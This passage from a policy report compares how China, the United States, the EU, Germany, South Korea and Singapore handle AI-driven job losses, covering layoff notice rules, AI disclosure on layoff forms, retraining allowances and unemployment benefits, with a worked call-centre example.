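Su is the most clearly optimistic of the economists at the October seminar, arguing that technology increases employment in the long run. A commentary published by 环球网 in early 2026 applied similar reasoning to a widely discussed report about a hypothetical global crisis caused by AI in 2028. According to the commentary, markets would correct themselves, partly because companies would hire again once labour became cheap enough. Unemployment insurance, retraining, taxes and transfers would cushion the shock in the meantime.

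The point about cheap labour is plausible but not very reassuring. If people keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay while output rises, the result is an Engels' pause with low unemployment. The commentary also relies on the cushions that Cai considers too thin. Pearson had better evidence for calm. Very few companies in the OECD's survey had cut jobs because of AI, and he thinks any "jobs apocalypse" is still very far off.

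These optimists' arguments lead easily to the claim that the guidelines' caution would destroy jobs, though none of them made it directly. For example, a factory with 200 workers might be able to automate and keep 150. If it waits while a foreign competitor automates and takes a third of its orders, it will need only about 133. Waiting saves jobs only if the factory keeps more than three-quarters of its orders.

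Cai does not oppose rapid adoption either. In July he argued that AI could replace a source of growth that China is losing as fewer people are left to move from farms to more productive work in cities. In June he told China Economic Net that the state could hardly force companies not to cut staff to save money. He would rather let AI raise output and use part of the gains to protect the people it displaces, so the missing provisions on welfare and profits matter more to his case than the pace of adoption.

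## How do other countries respond to job losses from AI?

Most other governments let companies decide how fast to adopt AI, and step in when those companies cut jobs. The United States requires advance notice of large layoffs, the European Union requires consultation, and Singapore focuses on retraining and temporary payments. South Korea comes closest to China's idea of estimating a project's job losses in advance, but it assesses government policies instead.

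Many of these rules are older than today's AI and apply to layoffs from any cause. The measures written specifically for AI layoffs are mostly reporting rules in American states. After more than a year, no AI layoffs had been reported under the first of them.

### Who looks at the effect on jobs before AI arrives?

South Korea's Framework Act on Employment Policy provides for employment impact assessments of national and local government policies. Assessors estimate how many jobs a policy would add or remove and how good those jobs would be, and officials are expected to use the results. An assessment could cover a subsidy for automated factories, but not a bank's purchase of a chatbot with its own money. China's assessment rule goes further because it applies to individual projects, though mainly to those that officials already review.

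In Germany, the main scrutiny comes from employees, who can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff. The council represents all employees, whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the council in good time about planned technology, including AI, and discuss with it what the technology will mean for staff. The council can call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

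Section 87 gives the council a stronger right over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer cannot introduce it until the council agrees or a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides the matter. The rule covers call-centre software that records how long each agent spends on a call. But in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's consent, partly because the employer could not see the data.

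In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes used a 2016 survey to show that German workplaces with works councils generally had less digital technology than those without. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, councils were associated with more digital technology. China's General Office wants a similar pattern, with AI introduced first in dangerous jobs and more cautiously in others. German workplaces seem to have moved towards this pattern through negotiation, although the survey predates modern language models.

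The EU's AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on those workers. In employment, high-risk systems are mainly those that select applicants, evaluate staff, assign tasks according to personal behaviour or traits, or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. The requirement therefore covers software that ranks call-centre agents for dismissal, but it generally does not cover a chatbot that takes over their calls, even if all the agents lose their jobs.

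This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

### How much warning do workers get?

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 applies to employers with 100 or more employees. They must give 60 days' notice of covered mass layoffs (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, 2026). Closing a site or a distinct unit within it generally counts if at least 50 people lose their jobs. If the site or unit stays open, a layoff of fewer than 500 people counts only if it also affects at least a third of the site's staff.

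Under the US WARN Act, an employer that gives no notice of a covered closure or mass layoff can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Even so, Congress's audit agency reported in 2003 that employers had given notice in only about a third of the closures and mass layoffs that appeared to be covered. Workers generally have to sue to enforce the act, because the Department of Labor has no power to enforce it.

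Under the EU's 1998 directive on collective redundancies, an employer planning large job cuts must consult workers' representatives in good time and try to reach an agreement. The talks must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to help affected workers redeploy or retrain. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that notice. Member states choose between two sets of thresholds for when these rules apply. Under one, a workplace with at least 300 employees is covered if it dismisses at least 30 people within 30 days.

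There is good evidence that early warning of layoffs helps workers. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, by Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues, studies Swedish workers around age 55, when many become entitled to longer notice. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. The study covers older workers in a country with strong employment services, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. It still supports telling workers early, which is the part of China's voluntary buffer period that costs companies least.

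Besides requiring advance warning of layoffs, South Korea has since May 2020 required companies with at least 1,000 employees to offer career advice, training or job-search help to staff aged 50 or over who are leaving involuntarily. China's guidelines encourage companies to offer such help to affected workers of any age, but don't require it. The Korean rule would do little for young people, whom AI seems to be hurting most.

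In Singapore, employers with at least ten staff must report each redundancy to the Ministry of Manpower within five working days of telling the worker. This lets officials offer help quickly but gives the worker no extra warning.

### New York asked about automation, and no company said yes

In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. Employers must file the form at least 90 days ahead, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. They tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts, then name the technology on a second screen.

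In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

Yet US employers had publicly blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21 percent of the total, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. New York has about 6 percent of US jobs, so its proportional share of the 2025 figure would be roughly 3,300. Some of those cuts would have been too small to require a notice, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

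The legal risk that discourages Chinese employers from mentioning AI is much smaller in the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. American companies may worry about their reputation, or be unsure whether AI "contributed" when sales were also falling. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". China's planned survey could have the same problem if it only asks companies how many people AI has replaced.

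Other states are introducing more detailed questions for employers. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in their WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer's notice must describe the job functions that the technology will take over. The state must publish quarterly totals, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

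Earlier drafts of the California bill went further. One required 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would have had to give displaced workers the first chance to bid for other jobs in the company, and employers would have had to notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. Legislators removed all these requirements. The final law leaves the existing 60-day notice, coverage thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

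### Federal reporting bills

Congress is considering a bill that would count some of these missing jobs. Under the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced, listed companies and federal agencies would report four numbers every quarter:

- people laid off substantially because of AI;
- people hired substantially because of AI;
- posts that became vacant and that the employer decided not to fill because of AI;
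- people being retrained because of AI.

The Department of Labor would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter and decide which unlisted companies must also report.

The third number makes this bill more useful than a layoff notice, because it would capture many hiring freezes. The bill would still miss jobs that were never created, such as ten posts a growing company would have added without AI, because nobody held them in the previous quarter. The Senate text also has no penalty for failing to report.

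House members introduced their own version of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) in June. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would amend WARN notices to require employers to estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI and describe any attempt to retrain the workers first. Fisher Phillips notes that employers who made reasonable estimates in good faith would be protected if others disputed the percentages.

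Neither proposal is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026) questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. That is a good reason to collect facts, such as how many vacancies a company left unfilled after adopting AI, alongside employers' opinions about what caused the layoffs.

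New York's legislature has passed a broader reporting bill, the AI Labor Information Act. Under the New York State Senate's text of the bill, listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on how they use AI and how it affects hiring. In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

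### Paying people while they retrain

Singapore has focused mainly on mid-career workers. In 2024 the government gave every citizen aged 40 or over a credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars (about 3,000 US dollars) for selected courses. Since 2025, those who train full-time have also been able to claim half their recent average pay, up to 3,000 Singapore dollars a month, for up to 24 months in a lifetime.

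Singapore began a separate scheme, SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, in April 2025. It pays up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months to people who lost their jobs involuntarily and had earned no more than 5,000 a month on average. Payments start at up to 1,500 and fall to 750. Recipients must apply for jobs, attend career coaching or take courses.

Someone who had earned 4,000 Singapore dollars a month would receive an average of 1,000 a month, or 25 percent of their old pay. That is close to the 26 percent that unemployment benefit replaces for a worker earning 8,000 yuan in Chengdu. If the Singaporean is over 40 and trains full-time, the training allowance alone is 2,000 a month. This gives people a strong reason to retrain, which helps if the course leads to a job but is wasteful if they could have found one anyway.

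Germany has a publicly funded scheme that resembles China's buffer period. Since April 2024, its employment agency has been able to pay a "qualification allowance" (*Qualifizierungsgeld*) to workers who retrain for a lasting job with the same employer. The allowance replaces 60 percent of the net pay they lose, or 67 percent if they have children, and the employer pays for the course. To qualify, a company must generally show that structural change requires at least a fifth of its staff to retrain, or a tenth in smaller firms, and have an agreement with its works council or a union. Because public money replaces part of the workers' pay, even a company with thin profit margins might be able to take part.

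Germans who lose their jobs receive unemployment insurance at 60 or 67 percent of net pay, usually for up to a year if they are under 50. As in China, new graduates generally do not qualify, because they have not paid the required 12 months of contributions. They can apply for a means-tested benefit, though those under 25 who live with well-off parents may be refused.

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported in October that Senator Ron Wyden had introduced a bill to extend them to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps. The extension would be useful in a sudden wave of layoffs, but it might never start if AI reduces hiring gradually, and people who have never had a job would not qualify anyway.

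Senator Mark Kelly's proposed Make AI Work for Americans Act would create an AI Horizon Fund for training and a stronger safety net, financed by what one supporter called a "Big Tech tax", according to statements his office published in September 2026. This is close to what some Chinese economists have proposed, which is to give the public a claim on AI profits.

The United States has experience of retraining workers through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered long courses and extended unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to more lenient or stricter investigators, which made approval partly a matter of luck. Those who received help earned about 50,000 US dollars more over the following ten years, although their advantage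 in annual earnings faded. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

### The measures compared

"Binding" in the table means that a legal duty or entitlement, or an order to officials, exists now or has a fixed start date.

| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment or consultation before adoption** | | |
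| China | Employment-risk assessment of high-impact AI projects in market-access fields | Binding on officials, with no penalty |
| South Korea | Employment impact assessment of government policies | Binding on officials, not on companies |
| Germany | Information and discussion with the works council about planned AI | Binding where a council exists |
| EU | Telling workers about high-risk AI used on them | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
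| **Notice and help before dismissal** | | |
| China | 30 days' explanation to the union or staff before mass layoffs | Binding |
| China | Buffer period and early notice of AI | Voluntary |
| United States | 60 days' notice of large layoffs | Binding |
| EU | Consultation on collective redundancies | Binding |
| South Korea | Job-change help for staff over 50 at large companies | Binding |
| **Retraining** | | |
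| China | Subsidised AI courses | Voluntary for workers |
| Singapore | Course credit and training allowance from age 40 | Voluntary for workers |
| Germany | Qualification allowance | Voluntary for companies |
| United States | AI Horizon Fund | Proposed |
| **Income support** | | |
| China | Unemployment insurance | Binding for insured workers who qualify |
| Germany | Unemployment insurance at 60 or 67 percent of net pay | Binding for insured workers who qualify |
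| Singapore | Up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months | In force for those who qualify |
| United States | Extension of benefits to 52 weeks | Proposed |
| **Official reporting** | | |
| China | National survey of AI's effects on jobs | Binding on officials, with no duty to publish |
| New York | Automation question on layoff notices | In force, with no AI layoffs reported in its first year |
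| Connecticut | AI disclosure on layoff notices | Binding since October 2026 |
| California | AI details in layoff notices and published totals | Binding from July 2027 |
| United States | Quarterly reports of AI layoffs and unfilled posts | Proposed |

### Replacing 200 call-centre workers in three countries

Suppose a profitable company employs 1,000 people at one site, including 200 in a call centre who have each worked there for six years. It wants to use AI to answer all the calls and has no other suitable jobs to offer the 200. Assume the site has a works council if it is in Germany and no union if it is in the United States.

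**In China**, the company's best legal option is to use the rule that allows mass layoffs for major technological innovation. It must consult the union or all staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities. It must also pay six months' wages in severance, or 12 months' if a court finds the layoffs unlawful. The October guidelines add no duty for the company, though officials might assess the project's effect on employment.

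**In Germany**, the company may decide to replace the call centre simply because AI is cheaper. Courts do not usually judge whether a business decision is wise. They do check that the work has really gone and that the worker could not fill another vacancy, if necessary after reasonable training. The company must also go through several steps:

1. It tells the works council about the AI system while still planning it, and discusses the effects on staff.
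2. It negotiates over whether, when and how to make the cuts, and over a "social plan" to compensate the workers.
3. It notifies the employment agency, after which the dismissals cannot normally take effect for a month.
4. It consults the council on each dismissal and gives each worker two months' notice.

The council cannot make the company keep the call centre. But if the two sides fail to agree on a social plan, the conciliation committee can impose one. A common starting point is half a month's pay for each year of service, which comes to three months' pay here.

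**In the United States**, federal law generally requires a company closing a unit with more than 50 employees to give 60 days' notice to the workers, the state and the local government. The company does not have to negotiate, pay severance or mention AI. In New York, it must give 90 days' notice and state whether automation contributed to the job losses.

The next table adds up the minimum cost for each worker, in months of pay.

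| | China | Germany | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages during the minimum notice | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Severance after six years | 6 | 3 (typical, negotiable) | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **2** |

On paper, China's rules are the most expensive for the employer, but the German total leaves out the time that negotiations take. If they last four months and the company keeps paying staff whose work AI could already do, the German cost rises to nine months' pay. A works council can therefore often win better terms by negotiating slowly, and employers have a reason to offer more than the usual formula to finish sooner.

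In all three countries, a company willing to wait could avoid most of these costs by not replacing people who resign. The German works council would at least have a right to information about the company's staffing plans and could ask why it was not recruiting.

The rules also work badly if the 200 people are employed by a contractor. The company that buys the AI cancels its contract with the contractor and dismisses nobody. The contractor has to pay the severance, although it gains nothing from the AI.

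### What China does differently

Of the measures described here, only China's guidelines give officials a general instruction to be careful about the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries. China's government also has unusual power to act on that instruction, because it owns many large companies and directs much of the lending and investment in AI. It can influence a project before a company plans layoffs, whereas the WARN Act applies only after that point. But the government has also set high targets for AI adoption, so officials may choose not to use that influence.

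Chinese workers have much less independent power. All legal unions belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, and managers often have strong influence over the union's company branches. In the call-centre example, the Chinese union can comment on the layoffs but cannot force the company to improve its terms.

Independent unions have sometimes won limits on automation that no government imposed. American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that rules out fully automated port equipment. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot could enter the company's factories without an agreement. Independent unions can also give officials information that a company would rather leave out of an assessment, such as which jobs it plans to stop filling.

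Most workers lack this kind of protection. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and works councils cover perhaps two in five in Germany. Unions and works councils also represent people who already have jobs. Most would rather leave 20 vacancies unfilled than accept 20 dismissals, and the graduates who might have filled those vacancies have no vote. A government can consider those graduates when it decides which projects to support.
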